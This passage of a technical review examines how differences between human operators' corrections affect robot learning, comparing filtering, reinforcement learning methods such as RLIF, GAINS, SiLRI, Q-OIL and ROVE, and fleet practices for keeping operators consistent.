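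The box experiment suggests that filtering data pooled from several operators can remove a useful method that only a minority of them use. If one operator in three had supplied all the pick-and-place demonstrations, a laboratory that filtered by smoothness might have dropped the only person whose method still worked with the altered box. CUPID avoided this mistake because the researchers tested the policy with that box. If they had tested it only with the original box, the scores would have given them little reason to prefer that person's method.

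### Applying the filters to corrections

Operators intervene when they think the policy is wrong, so agreement with the policy is an odd test of a correction's value. The compatibility measure may reject a cautious operator's correction of an initial drift because the base policy is confident in the state where the correction starts. It accepts a permissive operator's rescue from the rim, however clumsy, because the policy has hardly seen the state where the rescue starts.

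Demo-SCORE would probably do the reverse. Its classifier takes only states as input, and contact with the rim is common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. A recording that starts at the rim would therefore get a low score even if the rescue is excellent.

Gandhi and colleagues ran a small test with real corrections on the round-nut task. Four operators each helped a robot complete the task five times, first without coaching and then with it. The researchers added each operator's corrections separately to the base operator's demonstrations.

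| Corrections from | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| Operator 2 | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Operator 3 | 31.3% | 21.3% |
| Operator 4 | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Mean | 25.7% | 25.7% |

Without coaching, every operator's corrections improved on the base policy's 13.3%, whereas full demonstrations from uncoached people had made the base policy worse on average. The researchers note that the robot needed help in only a few critical states, such as grasping or inserting the nut, so operators' styles had fewer chances to conflict. Coaching helped three of the four operators but made no difference on average. Each dataset combined one person's demonstrations with one other person's corrections, so the test did not measure the effect of combining corrections from several people.

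Filtering by outcome is simpler. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a system that keeps an episode with corrections only if it succeeds, to keep poor corrections out of the training data. This removes failed rescues, all of which came from the permissive operator in the earlier example. But it keeps a clumsy rescue that happens to work, and discards a good one if the robot drops the cup ten seconds later.

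### Episodes, segments and people

An episode can contain both a failed grasp to avoid and a neat recovery to learn from. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that discarding whole demonstrations can waste their good parts. Cutting out only the bad segments avoids this, but it did not always improve results. In Chen and colleagues' simulated test, filtering chunks gave 93.4% success, about the same as filtering whole episodes.

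In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate how long the progress between the first and last images of a recorded segment normally takes. A two-second segment whose progress normally takes half a second scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The method removes high-scoring steps and near-duplicates from the training data. On 1,500 real robot episodes with human interventions, it raised the success rate by 32.9 percentage points, 19.2 points more than filtering whole episodes with DemInf.

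This is the strongest evidence for filtering a log of corrections, but the log also contained the robot's own actions. The gain may have come largely from removing the robot's hesitation and drift rather than poor corrections. The scoring could also penalise good corrections. Part of each step's score carries over from the steps before it, and half of the final score is the average for the episode, so the drift that made a rescue necessary lowers the rescue's score, even if the rescue was prompt and skilful. The longer a permissive operator waits to intervene, the more the score drops.

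Filtering by progress is also risky because useful corrections sometimes undo progress. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked operators to return the robot to a familiar earlier position before completing the step. A progress filter might remove the return, yet policies trained on both the return and the completion outperformed those trained on ordinary corrections on three tasks with real two-armed robots, including hanging a shirt. The method needed about a tenth of the data that earlier work had used.

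Recoveries teach the robot to try again. If each attempt at inserting a hanger succeeds half the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. Recoveries are scarce in ordinary demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues found them in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large robot dataset. For their own data, they instructed operators to perform recoveries, and the operators stepped in when failure looked imminent. A laboratory may therefore be able to collect recoveries without relying on people who take over late.

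### What removing an operator costs

Removing an operator's data discards the good segments with the bad, along with any situations only that operator recorded. In the earlier example of drifts and contacts, dropping the permissive operator removes about half of all corrections but 40 of the 41 that start at the rim. Dropping the cautious operator removes 80 of the 90 corrections to a first drift.

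The example can also show when the loss is worthwhile. Suppose that every drift the policy fails to correct ends at the rim, where the policy has one more chance. As before, the cautious operator's corrections succeed 90% of the time on drifts and 50% at the rim, and the permissive operator's succeed 80% of the time on both. If a policy succeeds as often as the people it learned from, it fails after 2.3% of drifts when trained on both operators' data. Removing one operator's data roughly doubles the failure rate, to 5% with only the cautious operator's data and 4% with only the permissive operator's.

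Now suppose the cautious operator is better at both, succeeding on 90% of drifts and 80% of rim contacts, while the other operator succeeds on 80% and 50%. The merged policy fails after 5.5% of drifts. Dropping the weaker operator's data would lower that to 2% if the resulting policy matched the cautious operator, but the policy would have only one example of a rescue to learn from. It would have to recover from more than 45% of rim contacts to beat the merged policy. If it learned nothing from that example and never recovered, it would fail after 10% of drifts.

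Real trials of filtering have had mixed results. Leaving out two people would have helped on the hammer task, but in the T-shirt trial, training on one good operator's data worked less well than training on everyone's. Neither trial removed an operator from a merged log of corrections.

Scoring demonstrations one at a time ignores how they interact, as Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a thesis that includes the work on CUPID. Any one of the permissive operator's 40 rescues may be dispensable because the other 39 resemble it, but losing all 40 would leave the robot with almost no examples of rescues. The thesis also leaves open how much data to remove. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports a related problem with choosing data by their influence on a small set of reference demonstrations. Averaging that influence over all the reference steps selected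 many redundant steps and covered few states. The paper instead scores each step by its effect on the one reference step it helps most. For corrections, the reference set would have to include rescues, or the scores would give no reason to keep any.

Test runs can miss the loss as well. If the robot touches the rim in 5% of episodes, 25 runs have a 28% chance of including no contact. In that case, a policy that can no longer recover will look as good as before. Before dropping an operator, engineers could retrain without that person's data and start some test runs at the rim.

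## Reinforcement learning that treats corrections as fallible

Filters select which corrections a policy should imitate. Reinforcement learning can use a correction without assuming it was right, because the robot also receives a reward for finishing the task. Training moves the policy towards the actions that a critic estimates will lead to the most reward.

Reinforcement learning can settle some conflicts that imitation cannot. Suppose the gripper is 12 cm from the cup, the robot acts ten times a second, success earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. The cautious operator's 2 cm/s reaches the cup in 60 steps, which gives it a value of 0.99^60, or about 0.55. The permissive operator's 4 cm/s takes 30 steps and has a value of about 0.74. The robot's own 10 cm/s knocks the cup over and has a value of 0, as does the 6.5 cm/s produced by cloning the whole merged log.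 An accurate critic would assign the highest value to 4 cm/s, even though the permissive operator supplied only 10 of the 90 corrections.

A critic can also handle corrections that worked only because of what the same operator did next. The usual update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward for the step and s′ the next state. The update values an action as if the robot's own policy π took over immediately afterwards. If an operator approaches quickly and brakes hard, but the robot has learned to brake gently, the quick approach gets a low value.

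But the critic needs outcome data. If a cautious operator interrupts every fast approach, the data can't show whether any of them would have worked. In the running example, the permissive operator supplied 90 of the 110 visits in which the robot carried on, and therefore most of the evidence about the robot's own speed. The critic also can't learn differences that the reward doesn't measure, so it would value a near miss that carries no penalty as highly as a safe pass.

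### Penalising takeovers

RLIF, the method from Luo and colleagues, needs no task reward. The robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the steps, human and robot, and learns to avoid situations that make people intervene. The human's corrections can be poor as long as the timing of the takeovers is informative.

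Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors that were better at judging the robot than at controlling it. The table shows results for the weakest supervisor on each task, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger imitates the corrections.

| Task | Supervisor's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
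| Walking | about 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

With informed takeovers, the policies far outperformed the supervisors who trained them. When the researchers made the supervisors' judgement worse, the policies got worse too. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

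min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the expected reward of the best policy, V_ref is that of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and V_exp is that of the policy behind the supervisor's control. The minimum means that good judgement can make up for clumsy control. δ is how much worse the robot's action must be than the supervisor's to provoke a takeover, and ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy departs from the judgement and control policies. A permissive supervisor has a large δ, which weakens the guarantee. The proof also assumes that supervisors would never interrupt their own way of doing the task. Merged supervision can break this assumption, since a cautious operator might well interrupt a permissive colleague working at 4 cm/s.

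As the simulated lunar landing showed, a robot can avoid takeovers without doing the task. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original RLIF on a simulated cabinet, for 3,000 steps it performed about as well as a version that also received a task reward, then deteriorated rapidly. They therefore combined the takeover penalty with a reward for success in their own method, GAINS.

In the two-operator example, the penalty for moving at 10 cm/s averaged −0.8 per visit with the cautious operator, −0.1 with the permissive one and −0.45 across both. A critic that predicts a single number can learn only the combined average, which matches neither operator.

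### Learning the spread of outcomes

GAINS replaces the single number with a distribution. It gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. Each of its two critics outputs 25 values that run from the worst likely returns to the best. The training loss penalizes overestimates more than underestimates for the low values and does the reverse for the high values, so the low values settle near bad outcomes and the high values near good ones. To counter overestimation, the system also drops the highest predictions for the next state before using the rest as training targets.

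When the robot acts during training, the policy proposes several actions. For each one, GAINS averages the lowest 50% or 70% of the values, depending on the task, and the robot executes the action with the highest average. The policy still trains on the average of all the values, so the pessimism of using only the lowest ones affects only which proposals the robot tries.

An example shows how this would affect merged takeovers. Suppose a fast approach completes the task in 20 steps, and neither operator ever interrupts a slower one. A takeover carries a one-point penalty but does not change the finishing time. With GAINS's discount factor of 0.97, the fast approach is worth 10 × 0.97^20, or about 5.4, before any penalty. The table shows how many extra steps the slower approach can take and still score higher.

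| Source of takeovers | Scored by average return | Scored by worst half of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious operator only | 5 | 6 |
| Permissive operator only | 0 | 1 |
| Both merged | 2 | 5 |

On average return, merging dilutes the cautious operator's objections. Scoring by the worst half brings them back: 45% of the merged fast approaches provoke a takeover, so takeovers fill 90% of the worst half. The robot then accepts almost as long a delay as it would for the cautious operator alone. If that operator has noticed a real danger, this is what the laboratory wants. If the fast approach was safe, the robot has learned one person's taste for slowness. (GAINS's own loss blurs the distribution somewhat, because it squares errors of up to 10 points. With that loss, the 5 in the bottom row becomes a 4.)

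The distribution also does not identify who objected. One erratic operator who takes over in 45% of visits would produce the same distribution for a single visit as the merged pair, but the two cases differ over a whole episode. If an episode contains two such moments, both supervised by the same operator, the merged pair interrupts both in 32.5% of episodes, because the cautious operator tends to interrupt twice and the permissive one not at all. The erratic operator interrupts both in only 20%. Unless the images reveal who is on duty, GAINS would learn the lower figure in either case, because its update predicts what happens at the second moment without regard to who supervised the first.

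In tests with three training runs per method, GAINS reached 94% success on a simulated box-arranging task, compared with about 50% for RLIF with the same task reward and 19% for Sirius, which uses weighted imitation. Removing GAINS's pessimistic choice of actions lowered its success rate by 13.4 points and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. On two easier simulated tasks, a method that imitates high-value actions did about as well as GAINS. In these simulations, people decided when to take over but trained policies supplied the corrective actions, which favors imitation methods. On two real tasks, where people also supplied the corrective actions, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people supervised the training.

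### Following people where they agree

Takeover penalties use the timing of a correction. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, also use its content. They noticed that people pick up an object in much the same way each time but vary far more in precise tasks, such as hanging a decorative knot on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, imitates operators closely where their actions are consistent and relies on the critic where they vary.

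SiLRI fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state, with mean β(s) and average spread σ(s) across the six dimensions of the robot's motion. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while satisfying

‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1

A separate network sets λ(s), the strength of imitation in state s. It raises λ(s) while the policy is outside the limit and lowers it towards zero once the policy is inside. The policy then minimises

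[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

so it copies people where λ(s) is large and follows the critic where λ(s) is small.

With merged data, consistent disagreement between operators would widen the spread just as one person's hesitation does. Suppose that operators pass a bottle on different sides, with actions one unit apart on SiLRI's scale from −1 to 1, and agree in the other five dimensions. If half of the corrections go each way, either route has a squared distance of 0.25 from the mean, which is within the limit of 0.6, so the critic determines which route the robot takes. If nine in ten go left, the right-hand route has a squared distance of 0.81, which exceeds the limit, now only 0.4. Imitation then pulls the robot to the left even if the right-hand route works better.

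Agreement is also a poor sign of quality when one person supplies nearly all the data. In the earlier example, 98% of the corrections at the cup's rim came from the permissive operator. The spread of corrections there would mostly measure how consistent that operator is, and if the operator had a consistent bad habit, SiLRI would keep the robot's behavior close to it.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight real tasks. It reached 90% success in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading method that adds corrections to the training data without accounting for how reliable they are. On the knot-hanging task, SiLRI held 100% success after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. In a separate test on closing a bin, replacing λ(s) with a constant made performance improve quickly at first but decline later.

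To keep the comparison fair, the same person supervised every method within a task. In a further test, a skilled operator and an unskilled one trained separate policies to push a T-shaped block into place, a task that took them 99 and 125 steps on average, respectively. SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74% in the last ten minutes of an hour's training, while HG-DAgger's average reached 63%, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. There were only two runs per method, but the results suggest that SiLRI depends less than HG-DAgger on who is supervising. They do not show how well SiLRI would work if trained on both people's corrections at once.

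SiLRI's performance also depended on the purpose of the corrections. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of correction for training a robot to move a sandbag. One kind steered the robot back towards the desired path, and the other only moved it away from danger. SiLRI's success rate dropped from 66% with the first kind to 30% with the second, while the paper's own method, also called OHP-RL, dropped from 68% to 52%.

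OHP-RL pulls the policy towards the human's action and away from the action that the human overrode. It trains the strength of that pull towards

1 / (1 + e^−A), where A = Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_robot)

with the robot's action drawn from its current policy, so a correction matters less as the robot catches up. The range is narrow, however. Success earns 1 point, so both values lie roughly between 0 and 1, and the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even a correction that the critic rates as useless keeps some influence. Mo and colleagues used one kind of correction throughout each version, so they did not test a pool in which some operators retreat and others press on.

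### Rewarding corrections without rewarding trouble

*Q-OIL* reverses RLIF's signal by giving every step of a correction a bonus b, which encourages the robot to try what people showed it. But critics pass value back to earlier steps. With a bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step correction earns about 1.8 points, more than the single point for success. An ordinary critic could therefore assign a higher value to getting into trouble and being rescued than to finishing the task. A permissive operator's long corrections would increase the value of getting into trouble even more.

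The remedy is a second critic. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, and the optimistic critic adds the bonus for the present step but takes all future value from the task critic:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the policy's next action. The policy follows Q_opt and, to a small extent, imitates the corrections. Because Q_opt is never used to compute its own future estimates, the bonus stays on the steps a person controlled and does not spread to the mistakes before them.

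These updates imply that, for a given state and action, Q_opt exceeds Q_task by b times the share of recorded instances that came from people. At first only people slow down near the cup, so 2 cm/s and 4 cm/s both get the full bonus, even though one operator supplied eight times as many corrections. The choice between them can therefore depend on the task reward. Once the robot adopts one of the speeds, its own attempts lower the human share for that speed, and the bonus falls with it. With nine robot attempts for every human one, a bonus of 0.1 falls to 0.01.

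Until then the bonus is large compared with the return lost to delay. When the expected return is 0.8, a bonus of 0.1 outweighs a delay of 13 steps, so the robot can favor a needless correction for a while. A cautious operator's repeated interruptions also renew the bonus. The imitation term still depends on how many corrections each operator supplied.

When four people supervised the six methods in the simulated trial described earlier, Q-OIL had the highest success rate. RLIF did not learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, despite its strong results with simulated supervisors. Each policy in that trial learned from one person. On a real arm, a single person supervised three tasks. Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort.

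The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials. It never succeeded with a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning without the bonus. On a pouring task, Q-OIL scored 7 out of 10 and the other method scored 3, a gap that would arise by chance about 18% of the time. In simulation, the success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with two critics, but fell at high bonuses with one.

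### Grading corrections by their results

Large pretrained policies often learn from batches of recorded episodes instead of updating while the robot runs. RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used to train π∗0.6, grades the steps in such a batch by their advantage:

A = reward over the next N steps + V(s_t+N) − V(s_t)

Each step subtracts one point from the reward, and failure subtracts many more, so V(s) is roughly minus the number of steps left until success. The training prompt labels an action positive if A exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. At deployment, the prompt contains the positive label.

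RECAP does not apply this test to human corrections. It always labels them positive, on the assumption that operators correct well. It therefore uses results to determine which of the robot's own actions to repeat, but it imitates the corrections, where operators disagree. In the cup example, all 80 corrections at 2 cm/s and all 10 at 4 cm/s would be labeled positive, and a clumsy rescue would count as much as a neat one.

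The operator on duty can also affect the grades of the robot's own actions. RECAP trains V on the actual returns of episodes, including those with human help. If a skilled operator usually rescues the robot from the rim within seconds, V predicts only a small drop in return when the robot touches the rim, and the drift that led there gets a milder grade than it would with a less skilled operator.

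π∗0.6 more than doubled the number of successful espressos and difficult laundry items per hour compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 autonomous trials and 360 with corrections. But folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% more productive over two rounds with no corrections at all, so the gains do not show that the corrections were good. Amin and colleagues did not compare their rule with graded corrections, and they do not report how many people corrected the robots.

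*ROVE* grades corrections because humanoid robots with dexterous hands are hard to take over smoothly. A supervisor watches for trouble and switches control, and an operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment matches the robot's pose before steering it. The supervisor's intervention threshold therefore determines when a correction starts, while how it goes depends on the operator's skill.

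Even skilled operators tend to hesitate or pull the hand back at first. ROVE calls this period adaptation and treats only what follows as recovery. It subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 points when an autonomous run fails or the adaptation period ends. The penalty at the end of adaptation lowers the value of everything before it, including the robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation, but not the value of the recovery.

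ROVE's critic also gives more weight to good outcomes. Its loss is

|τ − 1{target < V}| · (target − V)²

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, an outcome better than predicted has a weight of 0.7 and a worse one 0.3. Suppose that half of the recoveries from a state take 100 steps and half take 300. The average value is −200, but ROVE's estimate is −160, which makes the slow recoveries look worse by comparison. If only one recovery in ten is fast, the estimate is −259, not far above the average of −280, so a rare good operator raises the standard only slightly. The system then labels the best 30% of action chunks as positive, whoever produced them.

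ROVE subtracts a point for every step, so it would score a correction at 4 cm/s above one at 2 cm/s if both worked. This per-step penalty favours faster operators, while a takeover penalty tends to favour the cautious operator's preferences. Either penalty can make a difference in style look like a difference in quality.

Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. ROVE also beat a version of RECAP on average, but the two used different critics as well as different labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading corrections. With a longer planning horizon, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced whiteboard success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials.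 The researchers name operators' differing skill as one cause of poor corrections but do not report how many operators they used.

### One person's noise and steady differences between people

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from one person at a time, or from an unknown number of people.

| Test | People who supervised | Were their data merged? |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, real arm | 1 | No |
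| Zhang and colleagues, GAINS | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues, main tests | 1 per task | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, skill test | 2 | No, separate policies |
| *Q-OIL*, simulation | 4 | No, separate policies |
| *Q-OIL*, single real arm | 1 | No |
| Mo and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Amin and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| *ROVE* | Not reported | Not reported |

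A method that can handle one inconsistent operator may still fail with two consistent operators who differ from each other. One person's random timing errors affect good and bad robot behaviour alike, so with enough data they add noise without favouring any action. A steady difference between operators can coincide with a change in the robot's behaviour. Suppose that a cautious operator supervises the first week and a permissive one the second. Takeovers become rarer, and the critic assigns higher value to whatever the robot happened to do differently in the second week. The stored data also still contain the first week's penalties for actions that the second operator would have allowed.

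No critic in these experiments received the operator's identity as an input. A critic that did could learn the penalties of −0.8 and −0.1 separately, but the laboratory would then have to choose a standard, perhaps the cautious operator's for glassware and the permissive operator's for plastic cups.

A direct test would take fairly little effort in GAINS's simulator, because trained policies already supply the corrective actions and people decide only when to take over. Researchers could train one policy under two people with different thresholds and another under a simulated supervisor who takes over at random, but as often in each situation as the two people do on average. The corrections would be equally skilful in both cases, so any gap in success would come from the consistent difference in timing between the two people.

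## How fleets and laboratories keep operators consistent

Weighting, filtering and reinforcement learning deal with differences between operators after the data are collected. Laboratories can also try to reduce those differences beforehand by giving operators written rules, dividing the work between specialists, or letting software decide when a person takes over. Robot fleets may benefit most, since several people can end up correcting the same policy, but fleet projects publish little about their operators.

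### Who corrects a fleet

*SOP* (2026), a report from the robot maker AgiBot, describes ten two-armed robots that restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The robots send every episode, including any corrections, to a central program that keeps retraining one policy for all of them. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve robots and two people, one of whom makes all the corrections while the other watches the robots and calls for help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots practised without corrections while people labelled episodes as successes or failures, reset the scenes and watched for danger. But the robots' starting policy came from an earlier stage in which operators corrected up to 16 robots.

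| | *SOP* | Zhai and colleagues | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that received corrections | 10 | 12 | Up to 16 |
| People who corrected | Not reported | 1 | Not reported |
| When to take over | When the robot fails or seems uncertain | When a second person, or a program trained on that person's choices, signals | When the operator judges it necessary |
| Operator identity in the training data | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; each frame has a human or robot label |
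| Differences between operators | Not measured | Not measured | Measured for whole tasks, not corrections |

The number of robots doesn't reliably indicate the number of operators. Two people were enough for twelve robots in HELP, so SOP's ten robots could have had anywhere from two to ten supervisors.

SOP balances its training data by task but not by operator. Within each task, it divides the samples between old demonstrations and new data from the fleet. The share of new data is

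e^(αL_new) / (e^(αL_new) + e^(L_old))

where L_new and L_old are the recent training errors on each kind of data and α is a constant above 1. The system keeps this share between 20% and 80%. Corrections that contradict one another are hard to fit, so they keep L_new high. The rule then samples new data more often, which gives the disagreement more weight without resolving it.

When the 96-robot project trained on corrections, it ignored the samples with the highest error in each batch, after the researchers noticed that 5% to 10% of samples had unusually high errors. They caution that a large error doesn't prove the human's action was wrong. If an operator supplied only a few corrections, in an unusual style, this filter could discard most of them, and nobody would notice without a record of who supplied each correction.

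The same project did measure how well six people could do the tasks themselves by remote control. Each person tried every task 20 times, and the table gives the number of successes.

| Operator | Flowers | Clothes | Phone charging | Stool | Phone packaging | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 88 |
| 2 | 19 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 13 | 86 |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 12 | 17 | 19 | 87 |
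| 4 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 73 |
| 5 | 18 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 18 | 83 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 67 |

Operator 6 had the lowest total but never failed at arranging flowers, while Operator 4 was the worst at arranging flowers and tied for best at packaging phones. A single skill rating for each person would hide these differences. A laboratory that dropped the person with the lowest total would lose one of its three best flower arrangers. The scores are for whole tasks, and the study does not connect them with anyone's corrections.

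### Written rules

Zhao and colleagues wrote a protocol for when to intervene in their experiments with SiLRI, the reinforcement learning method that imitates operators most closely where their actions are consistent. They had found that correcting even minor mistakes could slow training by making the policy too reliant on help. The protocol has four steps:

1. In the first three to five episodes, the operator takes over completely and finishes the task.
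2. When the robot later makes a severe error, such as heading away from the bin it should close, the operator leaves it alone until the episode times out.
3. If the robot makes a severe error twice in the same place, the operator takes over in the next episode at the point where the error first began.
4. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task.

Under this protocol, operators decide when to take over based on how often the robot has failed before, not on how risky the moment feels. If both operators in the cup example regarded the drift as severe, they would both take over as the third drift began. Without the protocol, the cautious operator would stop the first drift, and the permissive one would wait until the gripper reached the rim during the third.

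Operators still have to judge what counts as severe and what counts as the same place. If a cautious operator considers a two-centimetre drift severe and another doesn't, they will start counting at different times and take over in different episodes. Operators can also lose count across a shift change, when one sees the first error and a colleague sees the second, unless they keep a shared record.

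Zhao and colleagues treat the protocol as a guideline, admitting that people cannot follow it strictly while supervising a robot. They did not compare training with and without the protocol. They later compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one and described the skilled one as familiar with the timing of interventions, which suggests that timing still depended on experience.

The protocol also suits some learning methods better than others. In reinforcement learning, an episode in which the robot fails on its own helps train the critic to recognize what does not work. A policy that imitates only corrections learns nothing from that episode, and the failure might break a glass the robot is carrying. Zhao and colleagues used the protocol for every method they compared, which may have put HG-DAgger at a disadvantage.

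Rules can cover how to do a task as well as when to step in. *Learning from Fleet Experience* scores operators on ten steps for packaging a phone, in a set order, and often specifies which arm to use. This reduces differences in strategy, but an operator who uses a different method can fail even if it works. The six operators' scores therefore partly measure how closely they followed the procedure. Gandhi and colleagues' coaching also steered people towards one style, but on average it did not improve their corrections.

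### The cost of agreement

Averaging tends to cancel operators' independent mistakes, but not a mistake in a rule they all follow. Suppose 16 operators aim to approach a cup at 3 cm/s, and each person's usual speed is off by about 1 cm/s in a random direction. Their average will typically be within about 0.25 cm/s of the target. If a written rule instead sets the speed at 6 cm/s and the cup tips over above 5 cm/s, all 16 will teach the robot to knock it over. Hiring more operators would not help, and nothing in the data would look suspicious because everyone agrees.

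A shared rule about timing can also remove useful variety. The next table uses the earlier example of drifts and contacts, where each operator supervises 100 first drifts. It shows what two operators would record if a rule made both cautious or both permissive.

| Operators | Corrections at first drift | Corrections at further drift | Corrections at the rim | Contacts with the rim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
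| Both cautious | 160 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| One of each | 90 | 64 | 41 | 46 |
| Both permissive | 20 | 90 | 80 | 90 |

If both operators are cautious, the robot rarely touches the rim, but the policy has only two examples of how to recover when it does. The laboratory can make up for this by having operators record recoveries on purpose, as Hu and colleagues did.

### Specialised roles

In HELP, the teleoperator stays at a desk with a virtual reality headset and only corrects robots. The floor operator walks among the robots, presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help, and resets the scenes. In the formula for human gating at the start, the floor operator controls G, which determines when a human is in charge, and the teleoperator supplies the human action π_H. The robot stops when it receives the signal and waits for the teleoperator to connect, so if the teleoperator is busy with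 another robot, the correction starts later but from much the same position.

Zhai and colleagues want the teleoperator to be consistent as well as skilled. When inserting a test tube, for example, the teleoperator should slow down for the precise part and lift the gripper so that the tube clears the rack. They say that training someone to do this often takes weeks or months. Training one person takes less time than training everyone, but the policy also learns that person's bad habits, and the consistency lasts only while that person does the job.

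The floor operator's timing may be less consistent than one would expect from a single person. Someone who looks at twelve robots in turn, for two seconds each, sees each robot only once every 24 seconds. A robot that starts to drift just after the operator looks away will get help much later than one that drifts in full view, even though the same person is applying the same threshold to both.

The floor operator also resets scenes to situations in which the policy often fails. The teleoperator can then practice difficult moments without waiting for the robot to reach them, so the resets can provide some of the variety that would otherwise come from a permissive operator.

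The system also saves the floor operator's decisions. A vision-language model with two billion parameters learns to predict takeovers, using the moments when the floor operator pressed the key as positive examples and normal running as negative ones. The trained model can then trigger takeovers at that operator's threshold when the operator is away. If several floor operators supplied the examples, the examples would conflict, as they do for a merged policy. In the earlier example, the cautious operator took over in 80% of visits to a state and the permissive one in 10%, or 45% on average. A model that estimated this rate accurately and acted only above 50% would never trigger a takeover in that state.

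After one or two rounds of training, success on four laboratory tasks rose from 20–55% to 80–95%. The final policies also learned from selected stretches of the robots' own behaviour, and the comparison policies relied on the same two-person arrangement. The results therefore show that the arrangement can work, but not that it produces better corrections than a team of generalists.

### Takeovers triggered by the robot

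Another way to make timing consistent is to take the decision away from people. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that deciding when a robot needs help can be unintuitive and unreliable, and that constant watching is impractical when a few people supervise many robots. Their system calls for a person when either of two measures is too high:

- Novelty is the amount by which several policies, trained on different samples of the human data, disagree about what to do.
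- Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the robot's chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less.

The laboratory chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the robot's past states exceed it. Because either measure can trigger a takeover, between 1% and 2% of those states would trigger one. The budget reflects how much time people have rather than how much danger there is, so if the robot is in trouble 5% of the time, a 1% budget will leave much of that trouble uncorrected.

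Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. They report that with their method, the robots performed 80% better and the people 58% better than with the next best method.

*AutoIntervene* instead compares the robot's plans with behaviour that worked. It stores camera images and action chunks from all the data used to train the current policy. When the policy proposes a new chunk, the system finds similar images and checks whether the chunk resembles the actions recorded with them. A person takes over after several consecutive proposals fail on either image or action similarity. The policy keeps making proposals in the background during the correction and regains control after several consecutive proposals pass.

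The system sets its thresholds using successful expert demonstrations held out of training. If it allows 5% of scores on each measure to fail, it will flag at most 10% of proposals on good demonstrations as wrong. This controls the false-alarm rate but not the share of dangerous moments that the system catches. It can miss a danger that looks familiar, such as a cracked glass in the usual place. An operator might notice the crack, so it is safer to let people trigger takeovers as well, as HELP does. On real two-armed tasks, *AutoIntervene* led to higher success after retraining than takeovers chosen by people did, with less time under human control.

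An automatic trigger gives every operator the same kinds of situation to correct, which can worsen conflicts over strategy. Suppose the cautious operator steers left of a bottle and the permissive one steers right. When the cautious operator supplied 80 of the 90 corrections, the average action was well to the left. With a shared trigger, each might supply half the corrections, and a policy that averages them would steer straight into the bottle.

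The same change makes operators' success rates easier to compare, because the permissive operator no longer faces harder rescues. If the laboratory also assigns people to robots at random, a difference in success rates would reflect skill or strategy. The comparison works only if the log records who made each correction.

Operators still influence how long corrections last. ThriftyDAgger returns control only when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's, so an operator who prefers a different route from the policy's may stay in control longer and contribute more data. *AutoIntervene*, like TIDE, excludes chunks that cross a change of control, so corrections shorter than a chunk are lost.

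### What results from the field can show

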